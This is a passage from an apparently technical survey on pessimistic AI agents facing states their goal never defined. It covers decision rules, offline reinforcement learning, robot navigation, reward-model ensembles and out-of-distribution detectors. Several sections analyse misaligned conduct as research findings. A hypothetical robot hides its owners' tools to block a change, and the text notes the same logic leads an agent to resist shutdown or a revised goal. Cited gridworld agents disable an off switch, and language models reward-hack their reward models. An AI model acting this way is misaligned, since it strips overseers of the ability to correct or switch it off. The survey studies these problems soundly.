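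A pessimistic agent may not ask what its goal means, even if it plans consistently. If the agent in the three-plan example asks for the correct reading, it gets 100, 11.4 or 10, depending on the answer. The worst of these is the 10 it can already get from plan A. If asking reduces each outcome by even 0.1, the worst case falls to 9.9, so the agent doesn't ask. An averaging agent would give up as much as 22.14 for the same answer.

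Complete ignorance can also be impossible to escape. If an agent's set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for the worst reading, it will still include all of them after any evidence that doesn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. A slightly narrower range avoids it. If the range starts at 1% to 99%, evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the worst reading is wrong as if it is right lowers the upper limit to about 9%. Some philosophers conclude that complete ignorance is never a legitimate starting point. If they are right, the agent should start with a narrower range, and evidence can then raise the value it assigns to an uncovered state.

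### Possibilities the agent can't describe

An uncovered state may also be one that neither the agent nor the goal's author can describe in advance. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2017) model agents who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine. Such an agent uses a placeholder that means "none of the outcomes I know of", and we can infer from its choices both how likely it considers such a discovery and how much utility it gives the unknown. For example, if the agent is indifferent between plan A and a plan B that has a 5% chance of ending in something unknown, we can calculate the utility it gives the unknown from the utilities of the known outcomes. An agent can satisfy the model's axioms whether it fears the unknown and gives it a low utility or finds it attractive and gives it a high one, so consistency alone doesn't support a low value.

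Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that agents seem to learn from experience when they are likely to overlook possibilities. A chemist, for instance, may expect more surprises from a new compound than from table salt. If most past surprises of a certain kind were harmful, the chemist has a reason to give similar unknowns a low value, but that reason comes from evidence about surprises, not from ignorance.

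The assumption that unknown possibilities favor no option, and so cancel out, is plausible when the options are equally likely to lead to something unknown, as with two familiar routes to the same shop. It doesn't work for plans A and C, because A never leads to an uncovered state and C always does.

The agent could assume instead that an unknown outcome is as likely to be better than some reference value as it is to be worse by the same amount. The decision then depends on the reference value. Plan B is worth 11.9 and beats plan A if that value is 10, but is worth 8.9 and loses if it is −50. The possibilities people have already thought of aren't a reliable basis for choosing the value, because people tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that others discuss. These biases could make the unknown look better or worse than it is, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel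 out.

### The optimizer's curse

Some arguments for caution don't depend on the maxmin rule. One starts from the fact that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, which James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called the optimizer's curse. This also misleads offline agents that trust averages. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With 100 such options, it averages 2.5.

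Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing the options. If the options' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in an estimate has a standard deviation of s, then

corrected value = estimate / (1 + s²)

| Option | Estimate | s | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar plan that looks excellent | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
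| Unfamiliar plan that looks terrible | −4 | 3 | −0.4 |

Like a pessimistic rule, the correction makes the familiar plan the best option, but it also raises the estimate for the plan that looks terrible. As an estimate becomes less reliable, its corrected value approaches the average of all options, which is 0 here, rather than the lowest possible value. If the only familiar plan were certain to be worth −1, the agent should prefer a completely unknown one.

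*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, if the prior is right, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward after updating does at least as well on average as one that subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

The curse is therefore a good reason to distrust an uncovered state that looks excellent. If the goal assigns that state an arbitrary number, the number is not evidence of the state's value, and the agent should use the average value of uncovered states instead. This justifies a value near the floor only if most uncovered states are very bad.

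### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that states a goal's definition leaves out are probably bad, because human values have many parts and losing just one could ruin the result. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay its single best experience forever. He concluded that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless human values shaped it in detail.

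Suppose a good state needs 50 features to lie within certain limits, and an unplanned change has an independent 90% chance of keeping each one within its limits. Only about 0.5% of such changes preserve all 50. If the resulting state is worth 1,000 when all 50 are preserved and −200 otherwise, its average value is about −194. An agent that maximizes expected value would avoid it without a pessimistic rule.

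But the argument applies best to states that differ from familiar ones in many ways. A goal's definition may not cover a diamond made of carbon-14, yet such a diamond resembles an ordinary one in nearly every respect. If only one of the 50 features is at risk, the state has a 90% chance of remaining good, and its average value is 880.

A worthless state isn't necessarily the worst one. States that contain great suffering need many specific features, such as minds that can suffer, just as valuable states do, so an arbitrary state is unlikely to have them. The argument therefore supports assigning an arbitrary state a value close to that of a world with nothing good or bad in it. How bad that is depends on what could be lost. An agent making burritos on Earth could destroy nearly everything people value, which is far worse than failing to make a burrito. A probe choosing between two lifeless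 planets has much less to lose, so the fragility of value gives it less reason to prefer the familiar one.

### Why worst-case loss doesn't single out pessimism

If pessimism had the lowest worst-case loss, that could justify it without any assumption about what most uncovered states are like. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined whether it does for an agent that must choose one option using a fixed record of trials. They compared a pessimistic rule, which picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, with a greedy rule, which picks the highest average reward, and an optimistic rule, which picks the highest upper confidence bound. They proved that all three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, which means that no rule's worst-case loss, relative to the best option, is much smaller than theirs.

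Suppose one option is known to be worth 0.5 and another could be worth anything from 0 to 1. A pessimist takes the known option and an optimist takes the unknown one. Each can lose at most 0.5 compared with choosing the other option, the pessimist if the unknown option is worth 1 and the optimist if it is worth 0.

This balance depends on the range of possible values. If the unknown option could be worth as little as −200, the optimist could lose 200.5, while the pessimist could still lose only 0.5. Xiao and colleagues assume that every option's true value lies between 0 and 1, which excludes this case. Minimizing the worst-case loss supports avoiding an uncovered state if the agent has much more to lose there than to gain. That imbalance is an assumption about values and doesn't follow from ignorance.

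The three rules do differ on particular problems. Pessimism works well if the record contains many trials of a good option, while optimism works well if the record thoroughly covers all the bad options, because the agent then knows to avoid them. When the well-tested options are a random half of the total, pessimism has the smaller bound on its loss in at least half of cases with two options and at least 99.6% with ten. In simulations with many options, pessimism was nearly always the best of the three. But Xiao and colleagues proved that for any rule that does well on one problem, there is another problem on which its loss is many times larger than necessary.

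They therefore suggest a different criterion, which compares the agent's loss with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. Pessimism is nearly optimal by this measure, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. If a well-tested option is worth 0.9 and an agent picks an untested one worth 0.2, the loss of 0.7 counts heavily because the best option was easy to evaluate. The same loss counts for little if the untested option is the one worth 0.9 and a pessimistic agent misses it. This criterion suits a designer who doesn't mind if an agent misses a valuable but unfamiliar option, but it gives other designers no reason to care less about such losses.

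### Assuming the worst only about what remains unknown

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) offer a more limited defence of the maxmin rule. They argue that the physical world is too complex for any agent's list of exact models to include the true one. Their agent therefore uses models that make only partial predictions, each giving a set of possible probability distributions over what the agent will observe after each action. For example, a household robot could predict fairly precisely how objects will move but only broadly what people will do. At each step, the actual distribution can be any in the set, and it can depend on what the robot did before.

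Appel and Kosoy measure the agent's loss against the best reward that a true model can guarantee. Several models can be true at once, since a vague prediction and a more specific one may both be correct. If one true model guarantees an average reward of 0.3 and another guarantees 0.7, an agent with a low loss under both must earn about 0.7 or more in the long run. The agent assumes the worst only about what its models leave open, and it can become less pessimistic as it learns more specific models. In tasks with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length, their bound on the average loss per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves it. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

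The guarantee also requires a known reward between 0 and 1 for every action and observation, so it doesn't cover gaps in the goal itself.

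## When pessimism blocks useful action or resists change

Even if most uncovered states are bad, an agent that gives them all a floor value may find nothing useful to do. It may also try to stop people from changing the world.

### When no plan looks acceptable

A very detailed description of the world makes almost every state new. An agent that describes states by 20 yes-or-no features can distinguish 1,048,576 states. If it counts a state as covered only when that exact description is in its record, 10,000 observations cover less than 1% of them.

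| Yes-or-no features | Possible descriptions | Share seen after 10,000 random observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.99% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 26% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.95% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 0.0009% |

The table assumes that all descriptions are equally likely, but real observations tend to cluster. If each of the 20 features independently has its usual value 95% of the time, about 95% of new observations match a description in the record. Even then, a plan that passes through 20 independent states has a 65% chance of meeting at least one new description. Most of these states are just rare, and the goal covers them, but the agent still gives them the floor value. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about an agent that takes only actions it has seen its mentor take in the same state. That approach may work in a simple world, but in a complex one the agent hardly ever meets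 exactly the same state twice.

A better boundary doesn't help if every plan carries some risk of crossing it and the floor is very low. With a floor of −1,000,000, a plan worth 10 with a 1% risk scores about −9,990. A plan worth 1,000 with a 1.1% risk scores lower, at −10,011, even though it is worth 100 times as much when it goes well. Doing nothing is worth 0 and carries a 0.9% risk, so it scores −9,000, and the agent chooses it over both plans.

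If every plan is certain to end in an uncovered state at the same time, and the plans earn the same rewards before then, they all tie. If they get there at different times, discounting favors delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a floor of −200 counts as −180 one step away and about −24 twenty steps away, so the agent stalls for as long as it can.

An agent without guidance may simply act at random. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare pessimistic learners with ones that imitate recorded behavior. Unless a learner can generalize to states missing from its record, it has no basis for choosing there, and both kinds pick actions at random. Even with recordings of an expert, the worst-case loss of any learner is at least on the order of

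(number of states × effective horizon) / number of recorded steps

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the largest possible total reward is 1. With 1,000 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and a million recorded steps, the loss is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids random choices by deferring to its mentor when every option is worth 0.

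Doing nothing isn't always safe either. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Similarly, an agent that stops acting may drift into a state the goal's definition never covered.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a version of this problem in robots moving through crowded rooms. Once the surroundings become complex enough, navigation programs classify every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves, even though a usable path typically exists. This shows what happens when every route carries a heavily penalized risk, although it doesn't involve uncovered states, because the robot's goal covers collisions.

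*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives two explanations for why robots freeze in crowds. One is that the robot's predictions become too uncertain. For example, if its possible error about a person's position grows by half a metre per second, after four seconds that person could be anywhere in a circle of 12.6 square metres, and a few such circles can block a room.

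The other explanation is that the robot ignores how people will respond to it. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions alone cannot solve the problem:

1. Imagine that the robot knows everyone's exact path in advance and assumes that nobody will change course.
2. It has to fit its own path into whatever space the others leave free.
3. As more people enter the room, their paths fill this space, and the cost of the robot's best path keeps rising.
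4. Uncertainty only enlarges the area that the robot has to avoid, so real predictions can't do better than perfect ones.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's program therefore predicts everyone's paths together, including the robot's. It multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment:

1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²))

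The distance between the two is d, while h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two would collide, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at distance 3h. This makes futures in which both move aside more probable. If someone refuses to make room, the robot's observations eventually outweigh this expectation and it goes around them. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone will always give way, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

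In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested these ideas over 488 runs in a university cafeteria. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, an operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores cooperation | 126 | 63% |
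| Expects cooperation, assumes one known destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Expects cooperation, allows for several destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner that ignored cooperation tried to avoid people by creeping along the walls. This made it less safe, because the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls. Another planner drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever a collision looked too likely. It was always safe, but it stopped moving forward when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected the crowd, although the team tried to keep conditions the same for all planners.

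A pessimistic agent could make a similar mistake about states its goal's definition never covered. If it ignores people's ability to warn it or correct its errors, it may reject plans that are safe with their help.

### Measured costs of too much pessimism

An early form of worst-case learning judges each action by its worst possible result, however unlikely, as does the maximin rule that Harsanyi criticized. Gaskett (2003) found in experiments that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good, according to Cohen and Hutter, who cite a survey by García and Fernández.

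Gaskett proposed a milder rule, which calculates values as if the agent will take the worst action with some probability at each future step and the best one otherwise. If the best next action is worth 10 and the worst is worth −100, a 5% chance of the worst action gives the next state a value of 4.5, and a 10% chance gives it −1. The designer can adjust this probability, whereas the original rule doesn't account for how unlikely the worst outcome is.

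*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions, can be too pessimistic about rarely seen states, which hurts performance. The paper introduces a method that bases its estimates on several recorded steps at a time. In tests with a simulated two-legged walker, this method still performed well at a low pessimism setting, while conservative Q-learning did not. Overall, the new method performed well on 22 of 29 tasks.

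Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that excessive conservatism can prevent an agent from improving. They add a term to the value calculation that encourages imitating the recorded behavior, and their algorithm outperformed strong existing ones on standard datasets. Neither comparison shows how much caution alone hurts performance, because the new methods also change how the agent estimates values.

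Steier notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high. The agent can't measure the resulting loss from its record, but researchers can discover it by running the policy in a simulator that has the true rewards. For a state the goal's definition never covered, a simulator would help only if someone had first decided what the state was worth.

### Why a pessimistic agent may prevent change

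A pessimistic agent may actively resist change. For example, suppose a household robot's familiar world is worth 10. Its owners may install a new kind of kitchen that the goal's author never imagined, which would put the robot in an uncovered state with a floor value of −200. If the robot does nothing, there is a 50% chance that they install it. Hiding their tools reduces that chance to 10% but lowers the value of the outcome by 1.

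- Do nothing: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −200 = −95
- Hide the tools: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × −200 − 1 = −12

The robot hides the tools. How much the owners want the kitchen doesn't enter the calculation. In general, the agent interferes if

(reduction in the probability of an uncovered state) × (familiar value − floor) > cost of interfering

With these values, a reduction of half a percentage point is enough. With a floor of −1,000,000, a reduction of about one in a million is enough. A designer who lowers the floor to make the agent safer therefore also gives it a stronger reason to interfere. If the agent counts being switched off or receiving a revised goal as an uncovered state, the same calculation gives it a reason to resist.

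The floor limits how the agent interferes. Hiding tools may be a familiar action, but an unusual way of stopping the owners could lead to an uncovered state, so the agent prefers to resist change by ordinary means.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, no unprecedented event of the kind their safety theorem covers can help the agent increase its pessimistic value, a result they summarize as "Change is useless". This removes the agent's incentive to cause such events. The agent can still have an incentive to prevent them, because the altered model in the proof predicts zero reward after the event, whoever causes it. If the agent expects other people to cause the event, it can raise its pessimistic value by stopping them.

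### Gridworld experiments on interference

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this kind of interference with penalties for side effects. At each step, their agent receives

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

where β sets the strength of the penalty. One measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. If there are 100 states and the agent has made 10 of them permanently unreachable, the deviation is 0.1.

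In one small grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. An agent without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8, on a scale where 0 means interfering and 1 means behaving as intended.

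With relative reachability measured from the starting state, the score fell to 0. The agent removed the sushi to stop the person from eating it, because eating it would make the starting state and others like it unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and reported the one that performed best. A weaker penalty probably didn't help because interfering took the agent no extra time.

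They also tested two other baselines. One was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, which removed the interference because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it caused a different problem in a grid where the agent earned a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

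The other baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Agents with this baseline avoided both problems. But putting a vase on a belt does no immediate damage, so the agent has to simulate what would happen later with and without the action.

Another experiment shows how a penalty can fail when it reaches its maximum. The agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would stay forever, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable. One penalty depended only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline state. Both routes made returning impossible, so both received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability penalized the corner route more, because it made more states unreachable. A single floor value has the same weakness as the first penalty, since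 an agent that is certain to enter an uncovered state has no reason to limit the damage there.

These results apply only partly to floor values. The sushi agent avoided losing access to states, while a pessimistic agent avoids entering states outside its boundary. A goal's author could easily have considered the state where the meal is eaten, in which case the floor wouldn't apply to it. The pessimistic agent most like the sushi agent is one whose boundary fits tightly around its past observations, because any lasting change then takes it outside. The experiments also used tiny grids and a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing, so they show that the incentive can arise but not how strong it would be in a realistic setting.

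### What each remedy gives up

Coarser descriptions make more states look familiar. If an agent drops 10 of its 20 yes-or-no features, its 10,000 observations cover nearly all the remaining descriptions. But each coarse description stands for 1,024 detailed ones. If one of the dropped features records whether food is poisoned, a single safe meal also makes 512 poisoned variants look familiar.

A softer penalty lets the agent accept more risk, but the penalty may need to be very soft to prevent interference. The household robot would still hide the tools unless the floor were at least 7.5. By the earlier formula for acceptable risk, an agent with that floor would give up a guaranteed 10 for a plan that has up to a 44% chance of ending in an uncovered state and is worth 12 otherwise.

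If an agent assumes the worst over a set of world-models, its designer can make it less pessimistic by lowering β, the share of belief that the set must cover. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 could still outperform people, who often fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99% certain. But with the weights in the earlier example, the safety theorem guarantees nothing when β is 0.99.

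If an agent compares outcomes with a default course, it no longer has a reason to prevent changes that would happen anyway. The household robot could value every outcome at 10 and subtract 210 times any increase it causes in the probability of an uncovered state. Doing nothing would then be worth 10 and hiding the tools 9, so the robot would leave the tools alone. But it would also have no reason to prevent an accident that would happen if it did nothing. The default can also be dangerous. In the car example, the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee because the car would have crashed anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

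The designer must also decide whether to penalize reductions in the probability. If keeping the old kitchen were worth an extra 5 to the robot, hiding the tools would be worth 13.5 and doing nothing 12.5, so the robot would interfere again. Penalizing changes in either direction would prevent this, since hiding the tools would then incur a penalty of 84, but it would also discourage the robot from stopping a leak of some unknown chemical. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a test with an off switch, using relative-reachability penalties that compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Agents penalized only for losses of reachability disabled the switch. Agents penalized for gains as well left it alone, but penalizing gains can obstruct desirable change.

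Updating the boundary or the floor as evidence arrives preserves caution about whatever remains unknown. But an agent that avoids uncovered states gets little evidence about them unless someone else, such as a mentor, provides it. Performance can also drop when an agent moves from a fixed record to new trials. In the experiments in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, this happened to agents trained with conservative Q-learning when they switched to an ordinary method for learning from new trials, and the drop was larger when the earlier training had been more pessimistic. Agents trained with a method designed to avoid the drop improved much more slowly.

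The timing of the evidence also affects whether the robot interferes. Suppose the floor of −200 consists of −20 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and the robot knows that its owners will explain the new kitchen one step after they install it. Even if the new kitchen turns out to be as good as the old one, installing it is worth −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11. Doing nothing is worth −0.5 and hiding the tools is worth 6.9, so the robot still interferes. To remove the incentive to interfere, the owners have to explain the kitchen before they install it, and the robot has to accept that the kitchen is worth at least 7.5. This only works if the owners foresee the change, and if their explanation is mistaken, the robot could accept a harmful change.

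## Bad states that pessimism fails to exclude

A pessimistic agent can give up a lot of value and still end up in a bad state. The floor applies only to states the agent recognizes as uncovered. Taking the lowest value across several readings of the goal helps only if the bad state has a low value under at least one of them. If the floor is too high, the agent may enter a bad state even after recognizing it as uncovered.

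| Cause | Example | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | A poisoned burrito matches the safe ones on everything the agent measures | The agent's ontology and measurements |
| Shared error | Every reading of the goal overrates long answers | The set of candidate readings |
| False familiarity | A search through many plans finds one that the detector wrongly accepts | The detector, or the limits on the search |
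| Harmful extreme | Every ingredient is within its usual range, but all are at the top of it | The shape of the boundary, or the way the agent chooses inside it |

### Features the boundary omits

No boundary can exclude a poisoned burrito if the agent doesn't measure the toxin. Lowering the floor or widening the margin for uncertainty doesn't help, because either change has the same effect on the value of the poisoned burrito as on that of an otherwise identical safe one.

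In their critique of detectors for unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues estimated how much missing features contribute to failures. They trained a simple linear rule to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones using the internal features that image classifiers compute. Learning from examples of both gave the rule an unrealistic advantage, but it still couldn't fully separate the more difficult sets. Even with features from the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, it scored more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.

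Adding measurements can make a change in a relevant one harder to detect. Suppose a poison shifts one measurement by five standard deviations. A detector that uses only this measurement, and wrongly rejects 5% of safe burritos, catches 99.9% of the poisoned ones. If the detector instead adds up the squared deviations of this measurement and 99 irrelevant ones, it catches only about half of them at the same false alarm rate. A box that limits each measurement separately avoids this problem, but it needs more examples.

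Li and colleagues found the same effect in a standard detector. Its score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the most informative combinations of features. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to identify these combinations, and the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar picture made the detector worse at recognizing others. A designer who doesn't know which poison to expect therefore can't choose the combinations in advance.

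### Readings that are wrong together

In Lavaland, the robot avoided lava that one sensor classified as the target and the other as grass. If both sensors had classified the lava as the target, every interpretation of the goal would have assigned a high reward to going there, so the minimum of those rewards would also have been high.

Suppose each of five readings has a 10% chance of overrating a bad state. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 0.001%. If half of each reading's errors come from a common cause, the chance is about 5%, and adding a hundred more readings with the same weakness doesn't reduce it.

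Language models provide a practical test. Developers ask people to choose between two answers, many times over, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They can then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to score highly on the reward model. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, generates N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Beyond some point, higher scores often go with worse answers, a failure known as reward hacking or overoptimization. In a group of reward models, called an ensemble, each model can serve as one candidate interpretation of what people want.

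In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its choices, and in some tests they first reversed 25% of those choices to imitate human disagreement. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. One pessimistic rule used the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean.

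With best-of-N sampling, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered performance.

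In these tests the judge was a model, and its smaller copies may have missed errors that people would notice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group, the models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on the two tasks with human preferences, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

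Varying the pretraining helped somewhat. On a summarization task, the summary that a single large reward model scored highest out of many beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered less, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

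Taking the minimum also required the reward models to share a reference point. Human comparisons show how much better one answer is than another, but not where the scale begins, so a reward model could add 10 to every score for a prompt without changing its predictions. Its score would then rarely be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained the two scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero.

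They then looked for sharp differences between the trained language models' answers and the human preference data, and found five that the ensembles had failed to prevent. In one task, lists made up about 8% of the original answers, whether or not people had preferred them, and roughly 50% after training. In another task, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence copied from the source. When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

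Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Some of the errors probably came from the data, since people slightly preferred longer summaries. New random seeds can't correct a bias that every member learns from the same comparisons. *UMM-RM* (2025), a later paper on a reward model that combines several specialized components, cites work on more varied reward signals and notes that even an improved single model can inherit systematic biases. To fix shared errors, a designer needs signals based on different evidence, such as factual checks alongside human preferences.

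### Detectors that mistake the strange for the familiar

Detectors can fail even on states that look nothing like the agent's record. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and use a linear formula for the scores in each region. Hein and colleagues proved that in almost every direction, the network's confidence approaches 100% far from the training data:

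1. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region that extends forever, and stays there.
2. In that region, the score for each class changes at a constant rate, and the rates differ under a very mild condition.
3. The gap between the highest score and the others therefore keeps growing with distance, which makes the network more and more confident.

With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network's confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. An agent that asks for help only when its classifier is uncertain would be less likely to ask in less familiar states.

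The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits. It also doesn't apply to networks whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, because their confidence falls to an even split between the classes. For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing high confidence on the worst variant of each one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an added class can prevent arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Neither remedy deals with a state like the poisoned burrito, which is very close to familiar states.

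Another approach is to train a model to estimate how likely each input is, and reject unlikely inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such a model on small pictures of animals and vehicles. It needed an average of 3.464 bits per colour value to encode new pictures of the same kind, but only 2.389 for photographs of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher estimated likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture, which means the model assigned a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the likelihood of a picture of the kind it was trained on.

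Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with other types of models and other pairs of datasets. It didn't always occur in both directions, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability density to the pictures of animals and vehicles. They traced part of the effect to how much the pictures in each dataset vary. Suppose, for example, that an input is 100 independent measurements, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The input with every measurement at exactly 0 has the highest density, about 5 × 10^21 times that of a typical input, although nothing close to it appears in the data. An agent that treated high density as a sign of coverage would consider this input safer than any it had seen.

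Li and colleagues argue that a better detector would not correct such results. A density estimate measures how common an input is among familiar ones. Like a classifier's uncertainty, it doesn't show whether the input comes from somewhere else. They tested 14 image models with detectors that reject uncertain inputs. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model classified how two sentences were related with 96.3% accuracy, but it accepted more than 90% of the sentence pairs from two other datasets.

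The usual improvements also have limits. Ensembles and other measures of a model's uncertainty about its parameters become less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate, because the possible models come to make similar predictions. Training a network to be uncertain about a sample of unfamiliar pictures lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%. Li and colleagues also trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and "other", using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It correctly labeled bottles and cans as "other" but often mislabeled hamsters and mice.

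### Searching until the detector fails

Even a low average error rate can be dangerous when an agent searches through many options. Suppose one possible answer in 10,000 is worthless, but the reward model gives it the top score of 1. The model correctly gives every other answer 0.5. With 100 samples, best-of-N has a 1% chance of returning a worthless answer. With 10,000 samples the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is more than 99.99%.

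Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this problem is general. They measure a reward model's error by its average squared error on ordinary answers, which is 0.0001 in the example. Their bound on the loss from best-of-N includes a term of about

√(N × average squared error)

This term is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000, and 1 is the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

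Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's original probability by (score − λ)/β, or by 0 if that is negative. The designer chooses β, and the algorithm calculates λ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, β is 0.1 and λ is about 0.4, so the worthless answers become about six times as likely as before. Their total probability is 0.06%, and generating more samples doesn't increase it.

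With a suitable β and enough samples, the loss is at most about √(C × average squared error), where C measures how rare the best answers are. If they make up one in 25 ordinary answers, C is 25 and the formula gives 0.05. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that uses only samples, their probabilities and their scores can generally do better by more than a constant factor. Pessimism therefore limits the damage extra search can do, but it can't make up for a poor reward model.

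The two methods were compared on several tasks. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the original language model on grade-school mathematics, with 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 | 0.87 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 4.10 | 5.61 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.12 | 12.03 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 13.12 | 12.44 |

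Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The setup also favored pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found but didn't adjust the number of samples for best-of-N.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalize each unfamiliar answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. When the network reproduces them badly, they treat the answer as unfamiliar and subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. The table shows accuracy when their method chose among 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model.

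| Test | Reward only | Familiarity only | Reward minus penalty |
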